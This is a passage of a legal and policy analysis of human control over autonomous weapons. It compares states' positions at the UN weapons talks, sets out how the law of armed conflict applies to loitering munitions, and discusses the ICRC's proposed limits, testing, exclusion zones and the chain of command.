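America's allies have not settled on one wording either. The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes two phrasings to Britain, "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and one to NATO, "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Although these may all describe much the same practice, a coalition commander would find it hard to tell from the words alone whether British, American and NATO officers could each approve the same mission.

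Britain and South Korea take positions between the United States and the states that want a treaty soon. UNODA's list of papers from 2025 includes one that they submitted with the United States, Australia, Japan and six others. Britain and Australia also signed a different paper with Germany, Sweden and others, but not the United States. South Korea told the May consultation that new rules are necessary, but that they must have clear definitions to be effective. It is therefore asking for a common standard that is more exacting than the compromise phrase.

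Israel opposed the compromise phrase in May 2025. In earlier statements to the Group, it argued that existing law is adequate and that human judgement will always be part of the process, applied across a weapon's life cycle. This position leaves room for indirect control, but the claim about human judgement is more a prediction about what armed forces will do than a requirement they could fail to meet.

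India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and has called a binding treaty premature. In March 2025, according to South Korea's delegate, India joined the United States and Australia in resisting blanket references to the "development" of weapons in the draft. This matters for indirect control because much of it takes place during development.

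Pakistan argued the opposite in the same session. It said that whether a weapon complies with IHL is settled long before anyone fields it, and gave the example of bias that engineers fail to remove during design. Pakistan therefore strongly emphasizes early, indirect control and also wants international rules for it.

China is harder to place. In its *Working Paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it distinguished "unacceptable" weapons, which states should ban, from "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

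- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control during the entire task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, so engineers could take almost any weapon out of the category by adding an off switch or preventing it from learning in the field. The munition on the coast falls well outside the category because it has a timer, a single target profile and fixed software. A weapon that met the whole definition would kill indiscriminately, which IHL already forbids, so the ban would add very little to existing law.

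China's conditions for acceptable weapons are much stricter. People must always have control over them and be able to suspend them at any time, which is more than France or Australia asks. Taken literally, this means a munition would not be acceptable if the enemy jammed its link and nobody could reach it. It would not be unacceptable either, and China's paper does not say what states should do about weapons that fit neither category. Since many of the weapons in dispute would fit neither, China could support a ban on unacceptable weapons while keeping nearly every weapon it might want.

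### The positions side by side

In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) names them. The list is the best available evidence of which states want common requirements, but it is imperfect because a state can be ready to negotiate and still hope for a weak result.

| State | Is direct control always necessary? | Should states fix the requirements together? |
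| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | No | No, each state should choose its forms and methods |
| United States | No, control is one means of compliance | They should clarify existing law and list measures, without a new treaty |
| Israel | No such demand, judgement applies across the life cycle | Existing law is adequate |
| India | No clear answer | A binding treaty is premature |
| China | People must be able to suspend "acceptable" weapons at any time | Yes, for a very narrow ban |
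| Australia | No | Accepts a common text, but was not among the 42 |
| United Kingdom | It depends on the context | Accepts a common text, but was not among the 42 |
| South Korea | No clear answer | Yes, if the rules are clearly defined; not among the 42 |
| Brazil, France, Germany | No | Yes, among the 42 |
| Ireland, Mexico | It depends on the surroundings and the target | Yes, among the 42 |
| Austria | Control is necessary in every phase, but may be indirect | Yes, among the 42 |
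| South Africa | Close to yes, since control means direct operation | Wants the text to name both control and judgement; not among the 42 |

South Africa is the only government in the table that comes close to requiring direct control in every attack. Russia is therefore far from alone in its best-known claim, that human control need not be direct. It is more isolated in holding that each state may decide for itself how to exercise control, since even the United States argues for a shared understanding of the law. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the Group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

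### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Governments that resist a fixed rule for conventional weapons have accepted one for nuclear weapons. In a 2022 joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. According to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024.

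Both texts require a person to take the decision every time, whatever the context. This is direct control in the sense of approving each attack. States can promise this more easily than a similar rule for missile defence, because the decision should be extremely rare and a few people at the top of a government take it. A ship's crew, by contrast, may have seconds to stop each of several missiles.

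The 2022 pledge is broader than the Lima wording because it also covers actions that inform a decision, such as warning a president of an attack. The Lima wording covers only the decision, so it would allow software to supply the warning and the advice. Both are political commitments, and Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither.

The Senate committee's draft defence act would turn part of this into American law. According to Liang, it would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, so a president could personally order a strike on targets that software had proposed.

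## Does the law of armed conflict require direct control?

Australia, Brazil, France and Germany told the Chair that an attack can comply with IHL without direct control. The wording of the main treaty, Additional Protocol I, supports them, since none of its articles mentions human control. Anyone who thinks the Protocol requires a person to approve or watch each strike has to derive that requirement from duties its drafters wrote with other weapons in mind. Whether the derivation works depends largely on what counts as one attack and when an attack begins.

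### The duties and the people who owe them

Article 48 contains the rule of distinction, and Article 51 the rule of proportionality. Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks not aimed at a specific military objective and attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. The proportionality rule concerns expected harm, so attackers who had good grounds to expect little harm have not broken it if they turn out to be wrong.

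Article 57 assigns most of its precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing weapons that keep civilian harm low, to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It does not specify who must take constant care to spare civilians, or who must call off an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is wrong or the harm excessive.

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) recounts how diplomats argued in the 1970s over the words "plan or decide". Switzerland feared that the words would burden junior officers with decisions that belong to higher ranks. But most delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. The duties therefore fall on whoever plans or decides. On the coast, this means the commander and some staff officers, while the operator who launches the munition on their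 orders may decide very little.

Several military powers have never joined the Protocol. It had 175 parties in June 2025, including Russia and China, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign.

Customary law narrows this gap, because it binds all of these states and contains much the same rules. The ICRC lists customary counterparts for distinction, proportionality and each of the precautions, and Jensen, who disagrees with the ICRC on much else, also treats the precautions in Article 57(2) as custom. But under the Protocol an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", whereas the ICRC's customary version requires a party to do everything *feasible* to cancel or suspend it. A state outside the Protocol could therefore argue more easily that it had no further duty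 once the enemy had jammed its radio link.

The Martens Clause, named after a Russian diplomat at the Hague conference of 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite it, arguing that the public conscience rejects killing by machine. Masahiro Kurosaki, a legal scholar whom Jensen quotes, argues that because the clause exists to protect people in war, it favours an autonomous weapon that would harm fewer of them. The ICRC left the clause out of its position paper of December 2025. The clause seems too open to settle whether somebody must watch each strike.

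### The case for judging in advance

Commanders have always relied on estimates made before impact, as when a crew fires a cruise missile at a bunker or a gunner fires at a position that nobody in the battery can see. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, trace the problem back to the first human who "hurled a rock in anger" and could not call it back. Such attacks can be lawful because IHL requires reasonable foresight and feasible precautions, not certainty. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances.

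Merel Ekelhof, whom Jensen's article also cites, describes a fighter pilot who cannot see the target in bad weather. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target. The pilot relies on that review, on the aircraft's computer to time the bomb's release, and on the bomb's guidance system, and does no legal analysis in the cockpit. Ekelhof concludes that military control is usually distributed among many people. If this pilot acts lawfully, the law cannot require the last person involved to reassess everything.

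But in all these cases somebody chose the particular target, and the commander on the coast did not. The delay can also be much longer with an autonomous weapon. The Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars, can stay in the air for nine hours. So the examples are good evidence that people may judge an attack before impact, but weaker evidence that they may judge a whole class of targets at once.

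Mines are a closer precedent. The ICRC regards a mine that its victim sets off as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, since nobody chooses who or what will trigger it. Armies lawfully laid such mines for a long time without watching them, which suggests that the general rules do not require direct control. But states repeatedly found the general rules too weak. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. In 1996 they added rules on fencing, monitoring and the working life of landmines, and in 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

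Jensen goes further than defending early judgement. He argues that Article 57 prescribes a targeting analysis but does not require human judgement, and that a weapon might one day carry out the analysis as well as a person or better. He wants the legal standard to be the "best application possible" rather than the best a human could manage. In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, made the familiar American argument that human control is not an end in itself under the treaties.

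Ney is right about the wording of the treaties, but Jensen's larger claim is hard to reconcile with his own answer to the worry that nobody would be accountable for an autonomous attack. He argues that Article 57 applies to commanders at every level who order such weapons into battle, because they plan or decide on attacks. If so, those commanders must verify the target and weigh the harm, and they could rely on the software's analysis only after judging it good enough for that mission and place. Jensen's account therefore still requires human judgement, but at an earlier point.

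### The case for judging each attack

In remarks to the CCW, Article 36 (2015) objected to talk of machines that "apply legal rules". It argued that the law is addressed to people, that computation is not the same as human deliberation, and that people must apply the rules to each attack, considering its circumstances. Article 36 also listed four things that weaken a user's control: a longer mission, a wider area, a vaguer target profile, and more people and objects that happen to match that profile.

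Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist whom Jensen quotes, explains why software might struggle to take over this work. Terms like "excessive" may be vague by design, to allow for context and let other people contest a commander's decision later. But a system that learns which attacks are proportionate needs precisely labeled examples, which can hardly exist for an imprecise standard. This is a serious problem for Jensen's future weapon, but not for the commander on the coast, who has weighed the harm personally and uses the software only to recognize radars.

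The commander cannot be sure that the surroundings will stay the same. The ICRC argues that people must gather and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions. The strike might be lawful even with the camper van beside the radar, because proportionality permits some civilian deaths if the military advantage is great enough. But nobody has weighed these deaths against the value of this radar, and nobody can take the precaution of waiting until the van leaves.

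How quickly an advance estimate goes out of date depends on the place. It may hold overnight on the open sea but fail within minutes in a town. Changing surroundings are a reason either to have someone watch or to set limits so tight that little can change before the strike. They therefore make direct control a legal requirement only where such limits are impossible.

### What counts as one attack?

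Under the Protocol, any act of violence against the enemy is an attack, even a defensive one. This definition leaves open whether a weapon that fires several times makes one attack or several. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) that much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons comes from this ambiguity. If every shot is a separate attack and a commander must assess each one individually, the law rules out autonomous weapons entirely, but a commander may leave a great deal to the weapon if everything after one activation is a single attack.

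The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) gives an example. At noon a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander uses it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots.

| What counts as one attack | Attacks that day |
| --- | --- |
| Each shot | 13 |
| All shots at the same target | 8 |
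| Engagements close together in time and space (Kwik's method) | 5 |
| Each activation | 2 |

Kwik presumably counts five attacks by treating the platoon as one and the tanks on the separate routes as four. The commander would then have to reconsider between routes, but not between tanks in the platoon. Article 36 likewise accepted that one attack can involve several uses of force, if the attack is bounded in time and space. But it feared that armed forces would stretch the concept of an attack to fit whatever their weapons could do.

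The definition of "attack" also affects proportionality. Suppose the commander on the coast allows three strikes instead of one, and the munition could find two radars in empty dunes and a third beside a block of flats. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander might weigh the deaths in the flats against the value of destroying all three radars. If each strike is a separate attack, the value of destroying the third radar alone has to justify those deaths, and it may not.

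The ICRC takes a position between these two. It treats each engagement of a specific person or object as an attack, even if the weapon fires several times. But several states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that attackers should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong to one concerted operation with defined limits, and gives the example of loitering munitions sent against radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system. The commander may then count what each strike contributes to the collapse of that system, but must still assess whether each strike is proportionate.

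Even if each strike counts as a separate attack, a person does not necessarily have to be present to approve each one. An artillery officer can approve five separate targets in one morning meeting, and a commander might likewise judge three possible strikes before a launch. To show that a person must be present, one would also have to show that nobody can judge the strike adequately beforehand.

The starting point of an attack also matters. According to the ICRC, an autonomous attack begins when a person activates the weapon, not when the weapon finds a target. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and with these weapons they can do so only before activation. The 1996 rules on mines support this view, because several of them apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

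The reasoning assumes part of what is in dispute. A supporter of direct control could accept that people must assess each attack and conclude that a weapon is unlawful if it prevents them from doing so at the time of the strike. Treating the attack as having started earlier, when somebody was still deciding, avoids that conclusion without refuting it. But if the attack is under way for the entire two hours, the attacker's duty to cancel it also applies throughout that time.

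### The duty to call off an attack

That duty provides the best textual argument for direct control, because an attack that must be cancelled seems to need somebody who can cancel it. But the duty arises only if the problem "becomes apparent", and nobody will see the van if nobody is watching the munition. Read alone, the provision would let an army avoid the duty by not watching.

The other precautions prevent much of this. People must do everything feasible to verify targets and take constant care, so they can't normally switch off a working video feed to stay ignorant. The ICRC adds that an army can't excuse skipping a precaution by pointing to its choice of an autonomous weapon, if another weapon would have allowed that precaution. If a slower weapon, or one with a radio link, would let an operator stop the strike and spare civilians, the law may require the army to use it. The ICRC also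 says that a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism doesn't fulfil the duty by itself.

Jensen's account is looser. He points out that some attacks cannot be stopped once triggered, and that those responsible must keep applying the law until the launch. After that, nobody can act for a short time if the weapon is a shell, but for up to two hours if it is the munition on the coast. Yet Jensen also writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from their own sensors. He would let the software call off the attack by itself, while the ICRC wants a person to be able to do it wherever feasible.

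Existing law thus seems to contain a conditional duty of direct control. Somebody should watch if the link works, an operator is free, and watching could prevent civilian harm. If the enemy has unexpectedly jammed the link, the duty may lapse for that mission, although a commander who expected the jamming should have planned for it. This falls well short of requiring a person in every attack, but it means that no government can treat intervention as an option it is always free to decline, as Russia's list of eight means might suggest.

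### The ICRC's alternative: control over effects

The ICRC does not demand constant physical control. In its December position paper, it says that because the people who use an autonomous weapon do not know which object will trigger a strike, they must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for any change they could reasonably foresee. In practice, they can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

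In the coastal example, if the civilian airport lies inside the box and its radar fits the target profile, the commander has to expect that the munition may strike it. In the ICRC's view, launching would then be an indiscriminate attack even if the munition hit a military radar. Launching without knowing what else in the area could trigger a strike would be just as unlawful.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC has in mind software that continues to learn after activation and swarms whose members produce behaviour nobody planned. It argues that using such weapons amounts to "blind firing". The second is any autonomous weapon designed or used to target people.

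For all remaining autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes these limits:

- They may attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.
- Limits apply to the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Armed forces may use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person must be able to supervise them, intervene in time and deactivate them, to the maximum extent feasible. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

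The restriction to military objectives by nature exists because other objects can gain or lose their military role quickly. A hotel is a lawful target while enemy troops use it in a way that helps their operations, but it may stop being one when they leave. A target profile for trucks that enemy soldiers have requisitioned will also fit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A military submarine is easier to tell from a merchant ship, and its military role does not change as quickly.

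The munition on the coast meets most of the requirements on the list. It searches for military radars within a fixed time and area, it may strike only once, and it has a timer in case the link fails. But people live near some of those radars, so the ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid the mission. The law of proportionality may allow it, because the commander judged that the likely harm to those people was not excessive.

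### How much of this is already law?

That last limit goes beyond existing IHL, which prohibits *excessive* civilian harm rather than all attacks where civilians are present. So does the restriction to military objectives by nature, since the Protocol also allows attacks on objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. IHL also does not generally protect enemy fighters from attack while they can still fight.

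The ban on unpredictable weapons is much closer to existing law, which already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit. But the requirement that users be able to explain a weapon's effects may go beyond that law. Engineers might show in thousands of realistic trials that a munition almost never confuses two types of radar, without being able to say how its neural network tells them apart. Its users could then predict its effects but not fully explain them. The ICRC would answer that enemy deception or an unusual setting may defeat a weapon in ways the trials did not reveal, so users have to understand how its sensors and target profile work.

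The ICRC openly wants new law. In its position paper, it bases its recommendations on existing rules and expects a rigorous national review to impose many of the limits it recommends already, but concedes that IHL "does not hold all the answers". In August 2026 the ICRC wrote that some additions would strengthen the law "beyond existing IHL", and regretted that the latest draft lacked both the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objectives by nature. That month its representative, Laurent Gisel, stressed that it was not seeking to prohibit all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026).

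Jensen replies to such proposals that states have not accepted any legal requirement of human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. This correctly describes what states have agreed. Greece and Germany have supported a degree of human control as a legal requirement, while the United States has not. *The Interpretation and Application of International Humanitarian Law*, a survey of the debate by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that contributors who recommend a measure to protect civilians often do not specify whether IHL already requires it.

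Governments can therefore agree with the ICRC that indirect control is sometimes lawful but disagree about which limits the law already places on them. The ICRC sees this disagreement as a reason to write common rules.

### Surrendering and wounded fighters

Preset limits work worst when the target is a person. A commander can often choose a time and place without civilians, but cannot rule out that an enemy fighter will surrender or be wounded. The Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or too badly hurt to defend themselves, provided that they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. A fighter can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds, so this could happen even during a ten-minute mission in an area the size of a football pitch.

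It can be hard to recognise when a soldier is surrendering or wounded. The ICRC notes that, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a weapon and raising both hands may look similar to one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France interpret it as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help.

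An obvious objection is that artillery is lawful even though it also kills people in these situations. A shell may land in a trench just after somebody there has raised their hands. The Protocol protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances *should* recognise, as out of the fight, and a gunner ten kilometres away often cannot know that someone has surrendered.

But an autonomous weapon that targets people scans each person before it strikes. Its sensors may detect a person's raised hands, and it may still attack because its target profile contains only the outline of a soldier. The people who sent it knew that it would attack despite the gesture. The ICRC warns that using such weapons in swarms or on a large scale could even violate the ban on denial of quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors.

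Better software might weaken this argument. The ICRC maintains that only humans can reliably assess such gestures in context, but it supports the claim with legal reasoning and examples rather than trials comparing people with machines. A future system might recognise raised hands well but still fail to recognise that a soldier is unconscious. Until a weapon can do both, the law gives armies a strong reason to have a person look before an autonomous weapon strikes a human being, or not to use such weapons against people at all.

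Restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects does not fully solve the problem. A tank's crew may be climbing out with their hands up when a munition identifies the tank as a lawful target.

### Policing

The ICRC's December paper deals only with the conduct of hostilities. Human rights law sets stricter conditions when police, or soldiers doing police work, use force. They may do so only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, so a police officer may not shoot a sleeping suspect, though a soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy fighter. Proportionality in an attack concerns harm to civilians near the target, while in policing it includes harm to the suspect.

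A commander therefore cannot establish that force is a last resort by deciding in advance which class of people a weapon may attack. That depends on what each person is doing at the time and on whether a warning or an arrest would still work. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC concluded that using anti-personnel autonomous weapons for law enforcement would likely be incompatible with human rights law. The case for direct control is much stronger in law enforcement than in an attack on a radar.

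The two bodies of law can apply in the same country at the same time, for example when an occupying army fights at the front and controls crowds in a town behind it. The ICRC fears that armed forces and police would carry anti-personnel autonomous weapons over from combat to crowd control. This is one reason it wants to ban them in war as well.

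## How can people control a weapon they are not operating?

If a commander may launch a weapon and then leave it alone, people have to control it through decisions made before the launch. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, suggests how to judge whether those decisions succeed. It argues that users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise their own judgement over the force in each attack.

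They sort the measures into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and interaction between people and the machine. The last group includes direct control, through supervision with a chance to step in, and indirect control, through training. They expect users to need measures from all three groups in most situations. But they accept that supervision might be unnecessary for weapons that attack objects in some narrow circumstances, if the other limits make it certain enough that nobody protected by the law is at risk.

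The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers funded by the German foreign ministry, draws a different distinction, between control by design, the technical features that make human control possible, and control in use, the procedures people follow. Its member Marcel Dickow described the two at a Geneva event recorded in Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). In the coastal example, engineers built a munition that accepts a box and a time limit, and the commander set both. Even a careful commander can do little to control a munition that accepts no limits, and being able to set a box helps little if the commander draws it around half the country.

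### Limits on the weapon

A limit on target types stops the weapon from attacking anything outside a chosen class, provided the software can recognise that class. The target profile may use heat, weight, speed, radio emissions or an object's shape in a camera image. The campaign group Article 36 notes in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) that allowing fewer target types can also reduce the number of unintended objects that match a target profile, such as civilian vehicles that resemble military ones.

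How often a match is wrong depends on where the munition is used as well as on its software. Suppose a munition recognises 95% of hostile radars and mistakes 1% of civilian radars for hostile ones. If an area contains two hostile radars and no civilian ones, every match is correct. If it also contains a harbour with a hundred fishing boats, each with a navigation radar, the same software will produce on average 1.9 correct matches and one false one, so about a third of its matches will be wrong. A commander therefore learns little from a test-range error rate without a count of the civilian radars in the area.

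The enemy can also set up decoys. Engineers can narrow the profile to exclude them, but the munition will then overlook more real radars. An air force losing aircraft to those radars will want the profile widened again.

A limit on area keeps the munition away from places that the planners haven't studied, and a limit on duration keeps their information from getting too old. The area limit depends on accurate positioning. If the enemy feeds the munition false satellite signals, it may search the wrong area of ten by thirty kilometres. A timer needs no outside signal, so it fails in fewer ways, but it is a weak safeguard alone. At 150 kilometres an hour, a lost munition could be 300 kilometres away when its two hours run out. A series of flights under heavy jamming, with a record of how far the munition strayed, would be good evidence for the area limit.

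iPRAW calls this arrangement "boxed autonomy". In a statement to the GGE, iPRAW warned that a box may let a commander reduce the harm the weapon does inside it, but doesn't make the weapon itself more predictable. The commander knows where and until when something may happen, and still has to find out from other sources what it is likely to be.

These limits do little if the weapon can change them, for example by enlarging the box after an hour without finding a radar. Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. But machine learning could change what the software identifies as a hostile radar without changing the box or the timer. The rule prevents this only if the target profile counts as a mission parameter, which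 it should.

Türkiye said in September 2026 that it read the corresponding paragraph broadly, as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to a United Nations transcript. Navigation, such as steering around a storm, seems harmless, but self-protection could range from dodging a missile to shooting at whoever fired it. Inspectors could partly check whether a weapon stays within its parameters by comparing its software before and after a mission, and testers could try to make it exceed them.

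Reliability means that the weapon consistently does what its designers intended. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) records that states removed the words "reliability" and "predictability" from the Group's final report, but a commander needs both qualities to plan. Every machine eventually breaks, so engineers also have to decide what the weapon should do when that happens. For example, a munition that loses its position can disarm itself and crash into the sea. iPRAW wants such failure modes to stop the use of force immediately, make clear what the operator has to do, and leave enough time to do it.

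A weapon can fail safely only if it detects that something is wrong. A broken sensor may trigger an alarm, but a civilian radar that matches the target profile will not, because the software has no fault to detect. Testers can disable sensors and cut radio links to see whether the weapon shuts down, but they need separate trials, with civilian equipment in view, to find misidentifications that trigger no alarm.

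Deactivation and self-destruction are often mentioned together, and the December draft joined them with "and/or", so a state could fit a self-destruct timer without giving operators a way to deactivate the weapon. Deactivation requires an operator who is watching and a fast communications link. Boulanin and colleagues report that the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. A self-destruct timer works without anybody watching, but it does not protect people whom the munition endangers before the time is up, and self-destruction may drop burning debris on a village.

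Timers and fuses can also fail more often in war than in trials. Israel's M85 bomblet, a small explosive that a cluster shell scatters over an area, had a self-destruct device and failed around 1% of the time in tests. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, investigators working with Norwegian People's Aid estimated from the unexploded bomblets that around 10% had failed. Article 36 welcomes such mechanisms but cautions against treating them as a solution on their own. An army that relies on such a mechanism should be able to show how it performed after months in storage and a rough journey to the front.

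### What testing can establish

Testing shows whether people can trust a weapon's restraints, but it does not itself restrain the weapon. How much it shows depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble the mission.

The number of trials determines how low an error rate testers can claim. Suppose they run 300 trials and the munition never picks the wrong target. A munition that picks wrongly 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. A perfect score therefore supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a claim of 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 perfect trials. Few armies will fire 3,000 expensive munitions, so they will rely on simulations, and somebody will then have to show that the simulated radars behave like real ones.

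The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the weapon will fight. Three hundred trials in a desert provide very little evidence of how it will perform in a harbour. Article 36 therefore wants tests to relate to "concrete rather than abstract circumstances of use". *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a United Nations tool for legal and military planners, offers one way to specify those circumstances. It describes fictional military operations and varies conditions such as the quality of intelligence, the presence of civilians and the state of communications. Each condition has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. Planners can ask whether an existing weapon could be used lawfully in a scenario, or use the scenario to work out how accurate a weapon's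 sensors and how precise its box would need to be.

The compendium deliberately gives no legal answers, so two governments could work through the same harbour scenario and reach opposite conclusions, though they would at least be starting from the same facts. It also contains a sensible benchmark, which is whether using the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as using a non-autonomous one for the same purpose. A munition with a 1% error rate might pass that test when compared with an exhausted crew using poor maps, but fail it when compared with a guided missile aimed at a radar that somebody has already identified.

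Armies do most of this work while buying a weapon. Boulanin and colleagues recommend adding trials by the soldiers who will use the weapon, because a limit that looks sensible to its designer may confuse the person who has to set it. Armies are also under pressure to buy quickly. SIPRI researchers briefed delegates in March 2026 on how states are changing procurement to adopt military AI faster, according to a UNODA notice. Faster buying need not mean worse tests, but cutting back on 3,000 trials would be an obvious way to save time.

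### Limits on the surroundings

People can also limit the harm a weapon's mistakes would do to civilians by using it where there are none, or by keeping them out while it is active. At sea and in the air, armed forces declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land, they can put up fences and signs. Boulanin and colleagues point out that navies and armies already use such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air-defence systems.

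A time limit on a munition works even if nobody nearby knows about it, but a warning sign works only if people see it, understand it, believe it and have somewhere else to go. Fishing crews may enter a closed zone because they need to feed their families, and refugees may cross a marked field because the road is under fire. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that signs and fences were ineffective at reducing the danger of anti-personnel mines to civilians.

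The enemy may also move troops into the zone or drive civilians through it. An army relying on an exclusion zone should therefore count how many people entered earlier ones, by day and by night, rather than how many leaflets it dropped. Even if the zone is empty, the commander must still make the legal judgements about the attack, though they are easier because there are fewer ways to be wrong.

### Training and the chain of command

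Somebody has to know how to set all these limits. Boulanin and colleagues draw on the work of John Hawley, a specialist in human–machine interaction at the US Army Research Laboratory. Hawley wants operators to learn how a system behaves in its intended environment and when to trust it, and to practise for the rare cases in which it goes wrong. Without such training, he writes, an operator becomes "a warm body at the system's control station". UNIDIR notes that interfaces let operators monitor a remote weapon and take back control, but that their usefulness depends on training and on how people make decisions under changing conditions.

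With indirect control, the planner may need training most. A planner who has watched the munition confuse a weather radar with a military one will ask about weather radars before drawing the box. This knowledge becomes outdated when engineers update the software, and skills fade without practice, so attendance records say little about whether officers are competent. A better test would be to give trained officers realistic missions, including some they should refuse, and count how many of those they approve.

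The chain of command connects people who each know part of what the decision requires. The engineer knows what can wrongly match the target profile, the intelligence officer knows about the airport, and the commander knows how badly the air force needs the radar destroyed. Under the December draft, states should operate these weapons within a responsible chain of command and control in which a human assesses the legal obligations. Such a chain prevents unauthorised launches and gives investigators somebody to question afterwards.

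But it assumes that information reaches everyone in the chain who needs it. If the engineer's warning about weather radars stays in an appendix that no commander reads, the munition can still hit a weather station even though everyone has done their own job properly. Boulanin and colleagues worry that spreading control among many people may dilute moral responsibility, because each can assume that someone else has checked. A fairly inexpensive exercise could reveal this weakness. Testers would plant a known flaw in the technical file and see whether the person who signs the launch order learns of it.

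### A ship's gun and a radar-hunting munition

The same measures can give very different levels of assurance from one weapon to another. The Phalanx, an American gun that many navies carry, has its own radar and can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without human approval. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so an operator has hardly any time to deliberate. The radar-hunting Harpy NG can stay in the air for nine hours, which gives people plenty of time, but it flies far away from them.

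| | Ship's gun against missiles | Munition searching for radars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What might match by mistake? | Friendly aircraft and decoys, but little civilian traffic flies fast and straight at a warship | Civilian radars and decoys |
| What keeps it in its area? | The gun is bolted to the ship and its shells have a short range | Navigation, which the enemy may disrupt |
| How old is the last human assessment? | The crew is on the spot and can update it until the attack begins | Up to two hours on the coast, and longer for a longer flight |
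| Who is at the intended target? | Nobody is inside the missile | The radar's crew, and perhaps people living nearby |
| What is a safe failure? | There may be none, since a silent gun can cost the crew their lives | Disarming and crashing somewhere empty |
| What must tests cover? | Fast objects approaching a ship, in various weather and under jamming | Many kinds of radar, landscape and civilian activity |

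The gun does better than the munition in every row except safe failure. Its target profile is a better guide to which targets are lawful, because an object that behaves like an attacking missile usually is one. Its designers can also test a large share of the situations it will meet, while the munition's designers would need to foresee every coast in the world.

The gun can still fire at the wrong target. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, the USS *Jarrett*, fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. The gun had stayed within its area and time limit, but the cloud resembled a target and a friendly ship was behind it.

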